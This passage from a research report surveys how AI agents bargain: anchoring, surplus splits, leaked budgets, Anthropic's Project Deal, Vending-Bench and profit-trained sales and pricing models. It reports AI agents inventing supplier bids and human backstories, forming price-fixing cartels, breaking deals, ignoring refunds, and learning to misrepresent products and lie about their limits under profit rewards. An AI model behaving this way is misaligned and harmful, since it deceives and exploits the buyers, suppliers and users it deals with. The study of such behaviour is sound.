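Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, got better prices throughout. But without a warning, o1 lost as much to the high opening price as GPT-4o did. QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 without a warning, and nothing with one. The evidence that reasoning protects buyers from anchoring is therefore mixed when they haven't been warned about the seller's tactic.

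The instruction may also have made the sellers tougher. In one pair of negotiations over the apartment, the seller without the instruction opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, while the seller with it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The second seller opened only $200 higher but settled $300 higher because it conceded less. The study measures the effect of the whole instruction, which may differ from the effect of the opening price on the buyer's judgment.

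After each negotiation, the agents answered a 16-question satisfaction survey designed for people. In 32 of the 50 GPT-4o cases that the researchers examined closely, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the inflated opening, despite the higher price. They suggest that the buyer treated the seller's concession from a high price as a success. The answers show that a company shouldn't rely on its buying agent's own report of whether it got a good deal, though they aren't evidence that the model has feelings.

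GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how far current models would follow an anchor. The researchers also told the sellers to open high, so the results don't show how the sellers would have opened on their own.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) tested anchoring more directly with AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets. When the researchers raised the seller's opening price for a camera from $520 to $550, the average sale price rose by $5 to $15 for the three Gemini models that played the buyer, or roughly a fifth to a half of the increase. Two of these buyers paid less when they made the first offer, but the third paid more. The buyers were old models here too, and the researchers chose the opening prices.

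### Who gets the surplus

The supply-chain simulations by Liang and Xu used more recent models and gave them no bargaining strategy. The prompts described the rules, the payoffs and how much each side would lose from delay. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated the quantity and the total payment with a seller who didn't. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations.

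Given the same prompts, models from different companies divided the surplus differently when each bargained with a copy of itself. The buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models, with a high of 91% for Qwen3-Max.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro often opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus, although nobody had told it to make extreme offers. Against the top models from the other two companies, it kept an average of 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. GPT-5.2, whose recorded reasoning focused more on fair splits and covering costs, averaged 43% as a seller, and Qwen3-Max averaged 27%.

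The models also divided the surplus more evenly than game theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the predicted share for the buyer was about 13%, but the models' buyers got 40%. When delay hurt the seller more, the predicted share was 91%, and the models' buyers got 71%. This tendency would protect a buyer in a weak position, such as someone whose only camera has broken just before a trip, but would leave a buyer in a strong position with a worse deal.

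Liang and Xu then ran negotiations in which the models could exchange only numbers. The differences between the companies' models remained, so persuasive language can't be the main explanation.

A stronger model tends to do better than a weaker one from the same company, but the advantage may be greater when selling than when buying. Zhu and colleagues had models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. When a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1% off the list price. Against the same seller, GPT-3.5 got 3.0% and a mid-sized Qwen model got 5.1%. At those rates, a camera listed at $500 would cost GPT-3.5 $485 and DeepSeek-R1 about $469.

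The weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more overall, while the weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1. Both figures depend heavily on expensive property, since the average payment was over $1.4 million. In other tests, changing the seller's model shifted the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model shifted it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. A better agent may therefore help a shopper much less than it helps a shop, at least with the models of 2025.

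### Agents that give themselves away

Many models make poor sellers because they concede too early. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had negotiated over the same imaginary house. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's floor was $225,000 and the buyer's limit was $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, midway between the floor and the limit. When GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini played both sides, the median price was $225,000, which left the seller with no surplus. Some of the model sellers disclosed their floor early, against their instructions.

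The researchers then varied how rushed each side was and how good its alternatives were. With GPT-4o-mini, the typical price stayed at the seller's floor even when the seller was in the stronger position. With GPT-4.1-nano, the typical price was at or near the buyer's limit even when the seller was desperate. These models seemed to settle on about the same price whatever the circumstances, so a seller like this would charge a desperate buyer the same as any other.

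Models can also be generous in a game without a buyer or a seller. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to every player, but the value of the other colors differed between players, so a trade could benefit both sides. In the version with three colors, people captured 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o captured 62%. People tended to ask for as many chips as they offered, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes at a loss.

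A statistical program written for the game requested more chips than it gave. Other copies of the program often rejected its offers, but it still earned the most. The researchers think training on cooperative conversations may partly explain why the language models were so accommodating. People played only with people and models only with copies of themselves, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o would be as generous to a person.

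Buying agents also give away information that a seller can use. Zhu and colleagues told their buying agents not to disclose the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller then based its offer on the budget, even if that meant asking for more than the list price. If a shopper's agent says it can spend $600 on a camera listed at $500, the seller might ask for $600, and some agents would agree.

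This is one of the clearest examples of an AI seller finding a weakness in a buyer. The researchers gave sellers a profit goal and rules about manners and secrecy, and the sellers then used the buyer's budget as an anchor. But stronger buyers, including both DeepSeek models and GPT-4.1, never paid more than the list price. The weakness may be specific to models, since a human shopper would probably notice a price above the one on the label.

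Buyers also tended to get smaller discounts when their budgets were larger. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller in the worst budget condition than in the best. Buyers with large budgets often accepted the first price they could afford, even though they were instructed to get the lowest price possible. A shopper who gives an agent a generous spending limit may therefore pay more than necessary.

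Some AI buyers didn't stick to their own offers. In one AgoraBench negotiation that Oh and colleagues describe, GPT-4o-mini offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, then went back up to $480 and accepted. People rarely haggle like this, so a seller's success against such a buyer is weak evidence that it would succeed with a person.

### Project Deal

Anthropic tested selling agents with real belongings in Project Deal, which it reported in April 2026. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents then posted listings and haggled over Slack without checking back with the employees. In the version where employees exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

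The company ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The participants didn't know about this difference.

Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the median price was $12. They also suggest a better agent helps buyers about as much as sellers, unlike in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues.

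A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was, with the same owner and buyer both times. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent was also Opus. The buyer had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it opened by saying it could spend up to $100. The seller suggested $75. The buyer's agent proposed to "meet in the middle at $55", although nobody had mentioned a lower figure, and the seller offered to split the difference at $65. People also tend to accept this kind of midpoint as fair.

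After the experiment, participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. These similar ratings don't show that the deals were equally good. If the bike's owner would have taken $30 and the buyer would have paid $80, both were better off at either $38 or $65, and either price could seem fair. The average can also hide disagreement, because a deal rated 1 and another rated 7 average 4.

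A difference was also hard for people to spot. Each person looked over an average of about 23 deals across all four markets, and a gap of two or three dollars is easy to miss. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could have been due to chance.

Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, and this made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After accounting for that, the difference was about $1, which could have been chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. But in the experiment by Takenami and colleagues, telling the seller to open above its target raised prices sharply. A general order to be tough may do less than a specific instruction about the first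 offer.

The participants in Project Deal were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market especially competitive. The project is therefore good evidence that people can fail to notice when they have a worse agent, but weak evidence about how a shop's agent would treat a stranger.

### Lies nobody asked for

Some falsehoods in these experiments had no commercial purpose. One agent in Project Deal explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model had slipped into playing a human. An agent that invents such details might as easily invent another buyer.

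The number of lies in a simulation means little unless we know what the prompt allowed. In eight of AgoraBench's nine markets, the rules let either side misrepresent facts, such as a product's quality, so a seller that exaggerates there is acting within the rules.

The models in the house negotiation had prompts similar to those for the human participants, so their lies are better evidence of spontaneous behavior. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of its negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano did so in 5%, compared with 3% for people. The differences are small given only 100 negotiations per model, but the results suggest that a model without special training will sometimes bluff as human negotiators do.

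Liang and Xu used an AI classifier to flag cases in which a model appealed to fairness in its messages to another model while privately reasoning about its own advantage. Google's models did this about 9 percentage points more often as sellers than as buyers, while Qwen's models did it more often as buyers. These cases show that models use fairness framing as a bargaining tool without being scripted to do so. They don't prove that the models were lying, because an even split can be both fair and in the seller's interest.

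Longer simulations have produced more serious deception. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and it scores the model on how much money it has at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that each model was simply told to finish the year with as much money as possible. The instruction didn't ask for deceit, but it set no goal besides profit.

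Results have varied by model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from the company that runs the test, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deception. It found no deception by Opus 4.8, which still joined price-fixing cartels, but less often. Opus 4.8 also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deception returned with a later model, Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

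Claude Opus 5 then set a record, with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that a rival, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

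Only some of this conduct hurts customers. Fable 5 was the buyer when it lied about a competing quote, so the victim was the supplier, although a seller could just as easily invent a higher bid. A price-fixing cartel makes customers pay more, but GPT-5.6 Sol's broken promise to its rivals saved customers money. The ignored complaints harmed buyers most directly, but a business can refuse a refund without exploiting anyone's reference point or sense of fairness, because it already has the customer's money.

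The customers were also simulated. If they can't retaliate, the business loses nothing by ignoring them, whereas a real customer can dispute a card payment or leave a bad review. TechRepublic notes that the result doesn't prove that Opus 5 would behave this way in a real business. The result is still good evidence that a capable model with a profit goal may choose to deceive or neglect people without being told to.

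### Human customers

Anthropic has also had Claude run a real shop in its office, in an experiment called Project Vend. According to TechRadar, an early version promised refunds that it never processed and told customers it would meet them in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. A customer who never receives a promised refund can't tell whether the seller is greedy or confused. Confusion is the better explanation here, because the shop was doing badly. Anthropic blamed much of the trouble on a lack of suitable tools, and in the second phase it gave the model software for tracking customers, deliveries and orders.

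Andon Labs has put AI-run vending machines in real workplaces and other settings. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, with more than 500 human users and over $14,000 in sales, and lists scamming customers among the behaviors the company watches for. These machines can show whether a model cheats people when real money is at stake. They are less suited to studying anchors and fairness claims, since a snack usually has a fixed price and costs only a few dollars.

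Other experiments on people also didn't test a model that had a sales goal but no instructions to persuade. The GPT-5.4 agent that bargained with students in Osaka made mildly unfair offers but had no sales goal, and the chatbots that steered readers towards sponsored books had instructions to persuade.

There is good evidence that models with a profit goal sometimes exploit other models or deceive simulated suppliers without being told to. These studies also document unkept promises and mildly unfair offers to human buyers. None of them measured how much more people paid because a model, without being trained or told to, used an anchor or a false claim about fairness.

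Results with model buyers can't fill that gap, because people could be harder to exploit than models in some ways and easier in others. A shopper is less likely than a model to agree to pay more than the list price, and many people would turn down a split that left them almost nothing. But a shopper can also enjoy a bargain, get tired of haggling or feel sorry for the camera's owner, and an AI seller could learn to use all three.

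## Does training for sales or profit teach an AI to exploit buyers?

Training an AI for profit can teach it to exploit buyers even if nobody gives it that aim. Pricing algorithms can learn to manage what buyers expect to pay. Language models that researchers rewarded for profit have learned to open with extreme offers and to mislead the other side. But the results depend heavily on what the developer rewards, and most of these language models practiced on other models instead of people.

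### Exploiting a bias without a concept of it

Suppose a shop lets a program set the weekly price of its photography course by trial and error, with revenue as the reward. Buyers compare each price with the last one they remember. Under the demand rule given earlier, a price of $40 sells 80 copies if buyers remember $60, but only 50 if they remember $30.

If the program's records include last week's price, it can find this pattern as a correlation, without any theory of reference prices. A sale brings in $40 whether the buyer values the course highly or merely thinks the price is a bargain, so the reward doesn't favor either kind of sale.

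The program might go further and set today's price to change what buyers expect tomorrow. That depends on whether its reward counts tomorrow's revenue.

### Planning two weeks ahead

*Dynamic Pricing Strategies with Reference Effects* (Popescu and Wu, 2007) models a monopolist whose customers remember its past prices. In the model, managers who ignore this memory consistently price too low and lose revenue.

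Two weeks of selling the photography course show why. Sales again follow 100 − *p* + (*r* − *p*), where *r* is the price buyers remember. The remembered price is $50 in the first week and the first week's price in the second.

A short-sighted seller charges whatever earns the most that week, which is $37.50 and then $34.38. A far-sighted seller counts both weeks. If it charges *p₁* in the first week, its best price in the second is (100 + *p₁*) ÷ 4, which earns (100 + *p₁*)² ÷ 8. It therefore chooses *p₁* to maximize:

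*p₁ × (150 − 2p₁) + (100 + p₁)² ÷ 8*

The best first price is $46.67, and the second is $36.67.

| | Short-sighted seller | Far-sighted seller |
|---|---|---|
| First week's price | $37.50 | $46.67 |
| First week's revenue | $2,813 | $2,644 |
| Price buyers remember in the second week | $37.50 | $46.67 |
| Second week's price | $34.38 | $36.67 |
| Second week's revenue | $2,363 | $2,689 |
| Total revenue | $5,176 | $5,333 |
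| Buyers' combined surplus | $4,023 | $3,372 |

The far-sighted seller gives up $168 in the first week and earns $326 more in the second. It keeps the reference price from falling as far, though not by raising it above the original $50. It does this without lying, because it did charge $46.67. Buyers lose about $651 of surplus, roughly four times the seller's net gain of $158.

### When steady prices are best

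Popescu and Wu proved that a far-sighted seller's best price eventually settles at a constant level if buyers are loss-averse, and cycles otherwise.

Suppose buyers remember only last week's price. A shop that always charges $50 earns $5,000 every two weeks. If it instead alternated between $60 and $40, buyers would see $40 as a bargain and $60 as expensive.

| How buyers react to a price change | Revenue at $60 | Revenue at $40 | Two-week total |
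|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses count equally | $1,200 | $3,200 | $4,400 |
| Losses count double | $0 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Gains count double | $1,200 | $4,000 | $5,200 |

Alternating between high and low prices earns more than a steady price only when buyers enjoy a bargain more than they dislike a price increase. Loss aversion therefore protects buyers from a seller that alternates its prices, although it also makes them easier to sway with a false price tag.

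The conclusion changes if buyers have long memories. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects*, Agrawal and Tang (2024) assumed that buyers compare the price with the average of all past prices. Starting high and marking down is then close to the best strategy, even when buyers are loss-averse, and a seller who keeps the price fixed can lose more and more revenue for as long as the product is sold.

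When buyers compare a price with the average over many past weeks, a discount lowers that average only slightly. After nine weeks at $60, one week at $40 lowers it to $58, whereas buyers who remember only the last week would now expect $40. The shop can therefore hold a sale for some time before buyers with longer memories stop seeing it as one.

Agrawal and Tang point out that websites now help buyers remember past prices for longer. Google labels some hotels as a certain percentage "less than usual", Amazon displays a "Was Price" based on recent prices, and CamelCamelCamel tracks price histories. These tools help buyers spot a false discount, but they could also reward a shop for charging a high price early on.

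### What the algorithm has to observe

In *Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning and Reference Effects*, den Boer and Keskin (2022) designed a pricing rule for a seller that knows neither the reference price buyers have in mind nor how demand responds to price. The rule changes the price very slowly, which controls how the reference price moves, and gradually collects sales data. Over time, its revenue falls behind that of a seller that knows both from the start, but at the slowest rate possible. They also designed a statistical test for whether customers are loss-averse.

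Agrawal and Tang's learning algorithm has a similar guarantee for buyers with long memories. Its total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of pricing rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly doubles the total shortfall and halves the average shortfall per round.

To learn such a strategy, an algorithm needs its own past prices in order, the sales that followed each one, and a reward that includes later sales. The past prices must also vary, because a shop that has always charged $50 has no evidence of how buyers behave when they remember a price of $60. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses simulated promotions to illustrate the problem. In its simulations, only the records of a firm that had changed its pricing policy over time covered the whole range of customer expectations.

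Most online shops already have this kind of data. The reward requirement may be harder to meet, because many commercial systems optimize only for the next sale or the next day.

### Coupons for 20 million customers

All of these results come from theory or simulation, but Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, tested a pricing algorithm on the customers of a large American home decor retailer. The retailer emailed each customer a daily coupon, and the algorithm chose whether it was for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off.

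The researchers trained the model on 90 days of records from 360,000 customers. Every day, it estimated how likely each customer was to buy with a 15% coupon and how much a better coupon would change that likelihood. It then sent the coupon with the highest expected revenue, within a discount budget.

Of the ten best predictors of how strongly people responded to a better coupon, only the size of the largest coupon they had received in the past week predicted a weaker response. The algorithm had learned a reference effect from purchase records, in which a recent 20% coupon makes the next good coupon less persuasive. The researchers helped by deliberately including each customer's coupon history in the data.

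In a 2024 trial with 20 million customers, the algorithm raised revenue by 4.5% and profit by 5.6% compared with the retailer's older system, which sorted customers into rough groups. Revenue from 12%-off coupons tripled, although the algorithm sent only about 12% more of them. Baek and colleagues conclude that it sent small discounts to people who were going to buy anyway and saved the large ones for people who needed persuading. The 4.5% gain reflects all of this personalization, and they don't report how much of it came from the reference effect.

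The deployed algorithm optimized one day at a time, so it responded to customers' expectations but didn't plan to change them. Baek and colleagues also worked out what a version that planned further ahead would do if customers remembered the best coupon of the past few days. It would send several poor coupons to lower their expectations, then a good one. With a three-day memory, a cycle might be 15% for three days, 12% for three days and 20% for one day.

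Every coupon in that cycle is a real discount, and a customer who understood the pattern could wait for the 20% day. The customers who pay more take a 12% coupon because they have forgotten that a better one will return.

### Training a model to write sales pitches

A language model can learn from sales in the same way, but it can vary more than the price. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write pitches for electronics from Amazon. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

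For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, copies of GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, wrote down their thoughts and picked the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the less popular pitch and trains the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the customers wrote, since their comments may reveal which parts of a pitch worked.

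El and Zou tested the trained models on another 1,024 products. Simulated customers compared each trained model's pitches with those of its untrained version. GPT-4o also checked every pitch against the product description three times and flagged misrepresentation, and El and Zou averaged the results. In a sample of 20 pitches, GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 18.

| Model and training method | Contests won against the untrained version | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
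|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results the figures come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point lead came from rejection fine-tuning, after which misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in relative terms. The 14.0% rise followed text feedback, which gave Llama a 5.9-point lead. Both leads are percentage points above an even split between two pitches, and no actual purchases were made.

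The absolute changes are small. After training with text feedback, the number of Llama's pitches that the checker flagged rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024. The whole increase came from one of the three checks, and in the other two the rate stayed at 2.54%. Qwen's increase under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches to 15, appeared in all three checks, but Qwen had become barely more persuasive.

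El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. This time Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% under text feedback, and every check was higher than before. Qwen gained even more with customers, winning 57.8% of contests, but its misrepresentation rate rose only from 1.17% to about 1.24%.

Misrepresentation increased in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, which is reasonable evidence that this kind of training encourages it. But the models that won more customers didn't reliably show larger increases, and some of the increases could be noise.

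### Did the lies make the sales?

El and Zou also tested pitches from the text-feedback version of Llama on people, asking which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is very unlikely to be chance. Training on simulated customers therefore also made the pitches more appealing to people, at least by their stated preferences.

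Most of this advantage must have come from descriptions that the checker didn't flag as deceptive. If 2.6% of the descriptions contained a misrepresentation, as in the simulation, and every one of those won its comparison, they would raise the win rate only 1.3 points above an even split. The trained model's win rate was 6.2 points above it.

Some of those descriptions may still have misled people. In El and Zou's example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case doesn't mention its material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentions "high-quality materials", which is vague but hard to disprove. After text feedback, the pitch specifies soft silicone, which isn't in the product description. The simulated customers had no way to check. El and Zou suggest that real users, who know things from outside the conversation, might penalize invented details, which could make training on real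 sales less harmful.

Feedback from real customers could also make exploitation worse. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the few users who were susceptible while behaving normally with the rest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model train itself on conversations with simulated users and found that it became significantly less honest even when only 10% of the users were biased. Neither experiment rewarded sales, but a shop's model might likewise learn to flatter or mislead the customers who respond well to it.

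### Learning to mislead for a better price

The pitches in *Moloch's Bargain* misrepresented products, and the customers weren't haggling over prices. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether training for profit makes a model lie about its limits. Their agents traded cheap groceries such as rice and salt.

In each round, the buyer and the seller sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The seller, a small Qwen model, was given the most the buyer would pay, while the buyer was given only a range for the lowest price the seller would accept. The seller's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero without a deal. It played each bargain 16 times, and training reinforced the attempts that ranked highest. The reward neither encouraged nor penalized lying.

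The researchers tried two training algorithms, which raised the average price by 35% and 47% of the surplus. For the used camera, with its $200 surplus, that would be $70 and $94. Under the second algorithm, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, equivalent to paying $505 for a camera worth $500.

The trained sellers also became less honest. GPT-5.2 rated their statements about their lowest price on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (openness against their own interest). The average score fell by 0.44 points under the first algorithm and 0.72 under the second. Training a buyer instead lowered prices and made the buyer less honest, so shoppers' own agents could also become less honest.

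Dishonesty and profit rose together, but the lies may not have caused the profit. Untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also misled buyers about their limits, yet these models got less than half of the surplus when they knew both limits and the buyer didn't. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the false claims weren't credible enough to move the price.

The tougher sellers also lost sales, as the deal rate fell by 13 percentage points under the first algorithm and 28 under the second. With failed deals counted as zero profit, the first seller's average profit rose by 31% of the surplus and the second's by only 18%, although the second charged more. Most shops don't know the buyer's limit, and without that information these sellers earned less than they had before training. Another version had practiced both roles with varying amounts of information, and as a seller that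 didn't know the limit, it earned more than before training, by 8% to 13% of the surplus.

The buyer was an untrained copy of the same small model, and it sometimes paid more than the goods would have cost elsewhere. A person who could buy the same salt for less next door would usually refuse. The experiment is strong evidence that a profit reward can make a seller less honest, but a human shopper would probably lose less than this buyer did.

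### Learning to anchor

A high or low opening offer needn't contain any lie, so a model could learn to anchor without becoming less honest. The clearest account of how this happens involves a buyer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized Qwen model to buy Amazon products from another language model. Its reward for a successful deal was:

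*(buyer's budget − price paid) ÷ (buyer's budget − seller's cost)*

A buyer scores 1 if it gets the product at the seller's cost, and 0 if it pays its full budget or walks away.

The untrained model made opening offers close to its budget. Over the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open much lower. It then pushed so hard for low prices that sellers kept refusing, and its progress stalled for the next eight rounds. After that, it raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals. From about round 30, it lowered its opening offers again, but it kept sellers talking and still closed around 90% of deals.

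In one test, a model had a budget of $56 to buy a beauty product listed at $70. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. The trained model opened at $10, rose to $25, and then got the product for $30 after saying it could go no higher. The low opening was an anchor, but the claim about its limit was false. The model learned both tactics from a single reward that had no term for anchoring or for false claims.

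The trained buyer captured 84% of the surplus in its completed deals, up from 24%. It got 41% against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that it had not trained against. As a buyer in the same position, GPT-5.4 got 18%.

A seller can learn the same lesson in reverse, as the profit-trained seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* did. An agent doesn't need language for this. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that Green and Plunkett (2022) trained bargaining agents on eBay records, and that these agents outperformed humans by anchoring more aggressively and haggling for longer.

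Bergemann and colleagues' own tests suggest why training so often leads to anchoring. In 15,000 negotiations between five general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3 opened highest as a seller, at about three times its cost. It then conceded quickly, closed the most deals and got the largest share of the surplus. An inflated opening offer has little downside against opponents like these, but people are more likely to get angry and leave.

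Profit training doesn't always produce a tougher bargainer, however. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen models to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus. When the smaller model sold to GPT-4.1, its share rose from 33% to 61%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, and the smaller model's share fell back to about where it had started.

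The researchers blame the reward, in which only 1 of 2.5 points depended on the surplus. The rest were for using the software correctly and making consistent offers. The model earned no more of the surplus point by walking away from a bad deal than by accepting it. It learned to close deals, which brought back the soft bargaining that imitation training had removed.

A developer can also use the reward to prevent bad behavior. Liu and colleagues gave their buyer the lowest possible score whenever it offered more than its budget. Before training, the model did this in about 10% of tests, but within a few rounds of training it almost never did. A program can check whether an offer exceeds a budget, but it is much harder to score whether "I can go no higher" is honest.

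### Learning to sound fair

Experiments have tested learned lying and learned anchoring more directly than learned appeals to fairness. An early hint came in 2017, when Lewis and colleagues trained bots to divide a set of items. Some bots feigned interest in an item that had no value to them, then gave it up as if making a concession. This tactic relies on the same norm as coming down from an inflated opening offer.

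Modern models talk about fairness before any profit training. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7, without such training, was selling a loaf of bread with a minimum price of $1.32. It told the buyer that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", and later called $2.30 a fair price for bakery bread and said that it couldn't go lower. Under dual entitlement, buyers tend to accept higher prices that they believe are justified by costs, so false claims like this can work in the seller's favor. The honesty score would count the claim as a lie, but the researchers didn't measure false cost claims or appeals to fairness separately, so we can't tell from the drop in honesty after training whether these became more common.

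Their example of a bag of salt suggests that training can make a seller's prices less fair while the seller still calls them fair. The buyer's maximum was $6.17 and the seller's minimum was $4.52. Before training, the seller offered "a fair price" and asked for $5.50. After training in both roles, it said it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00. A copy of the same model, playing the buyer, agreed to pay $6.50.

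## Where does legitimate bargaining end?

Almost everyone agrees that a seller may ask for more than it expects to get and keep its lowest price secret, but may not invent a past price. The hard cases lie in between, where a seller bluffs about its limit or influences the buyer without saying anything false. Software can refine those tactics more easily than a human seller can.

### The case for bluffing

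Suppose the used camera's owner, who would accept $300, says they can't go below $450. The buyer, who would pay $500, says they can't afford more than $350. Both statements are false, but many people would call this ordinary haggling.

Albert Carr made the best-known case for bluffing in a 1968 Harvard Business Review article. Lee quotes his central comparison in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*: "No one expects poker to be played on the ethical principles preached in churches." Carr thought that business, like poker, has its own rules, and that bluffing within them doesn't reflect on a person's character. The comparison fits the camera sale fairly well, because each side expects the other to bluff, can bluff in return, and can walk away.

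In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Carson argues that a homeowner who would take $80,000 isn't lying when telling a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest acceptable price. It would be a lie under the dictionary definition, a deliberate falsehood meant to deceive. Carson rejects that definition because a witness who gives false testimony after a video has already exposed him is lying, even if he has no hope of deceiving anyone. In Carson's view, a lie is roughly a deliberate falsehood whose truth the speaker vouches for, and people who haggle don't vouch for what they say about their lowest price.

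Carson adds that misstating your limit is usually acceptable if you have good reason to think the other side is doing the same, and usually wrong if you don't. He also distinguishes a seller's limit from facts about the goods. Falsely saying "I can't go below $450" may be a fair bluff, but falsely saying the shutter has never been repaired is not.

People lie about much more than their limits. *A Lie Is a Lie* (Sherwood, 2021) describes an experiment in which 96 MBA students negotiated to buy a truck part that they knew would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 2% told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. The length of the contract affected what the deal was worth to the supplier, so Carson's defense doesn't cover those lies.

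### Did the buyer agree to this?

Sherwood rejects even the narrow defense. He imagines a salesman, Zach, who has had no inquiries about a new machine but tells a customer that other buyers are very interested and that his boss forbids discounts. If he and the customer had agreed that such statements needn't be true, saying so aloud would do no harm. But if Zach added that his claims might be false, the customer would ignore them. Zach wants the customer to believe him, so he can't be relying on an agreement that his claims needn't be true.

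One reply is that a bluff still carries information. An experienced buyer may infer from "I can't go below $450" that the owner will be stubborn, even if nobody takes the number literally. Sherwood doubts that a statement everyone discounts can signal much, but people do haggle this way and reach agreements.

His other, more damaging objection is that some buyers, such as a teenager buying a first used car, have never agreed to the game. Buyers who expect a lie don't thereby consent to it, any more than people in a high-crime area consent to being mugged. And someone who needs a car to get to work can't easily refuse to play. Sherwood makes a partial exception for tourist bazaars, where everybody expects lies and nobody needs the goods.

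Some defenders of bluffing therefore appeal to risk instead of consent. A person who joins a poker game can't complain about a bluff, even after announcing that they disapprove of bluffing, because they knew the others would bluff. This argument covers experienced buyers who haggle by choice, but not people who don't know the custom or anyone on whom it would be unfair to place the risk.

Carson has also defended bluffing as self-defense against a bluffer. Sherwood answers that a lie you have seen through can't mislead you, so you have little to defend yourself against. Carson thinks even a failed lie can unsettle people and make them reveal their preferences, but he concedes that self-defense seldom justifies lying in a negotiation.

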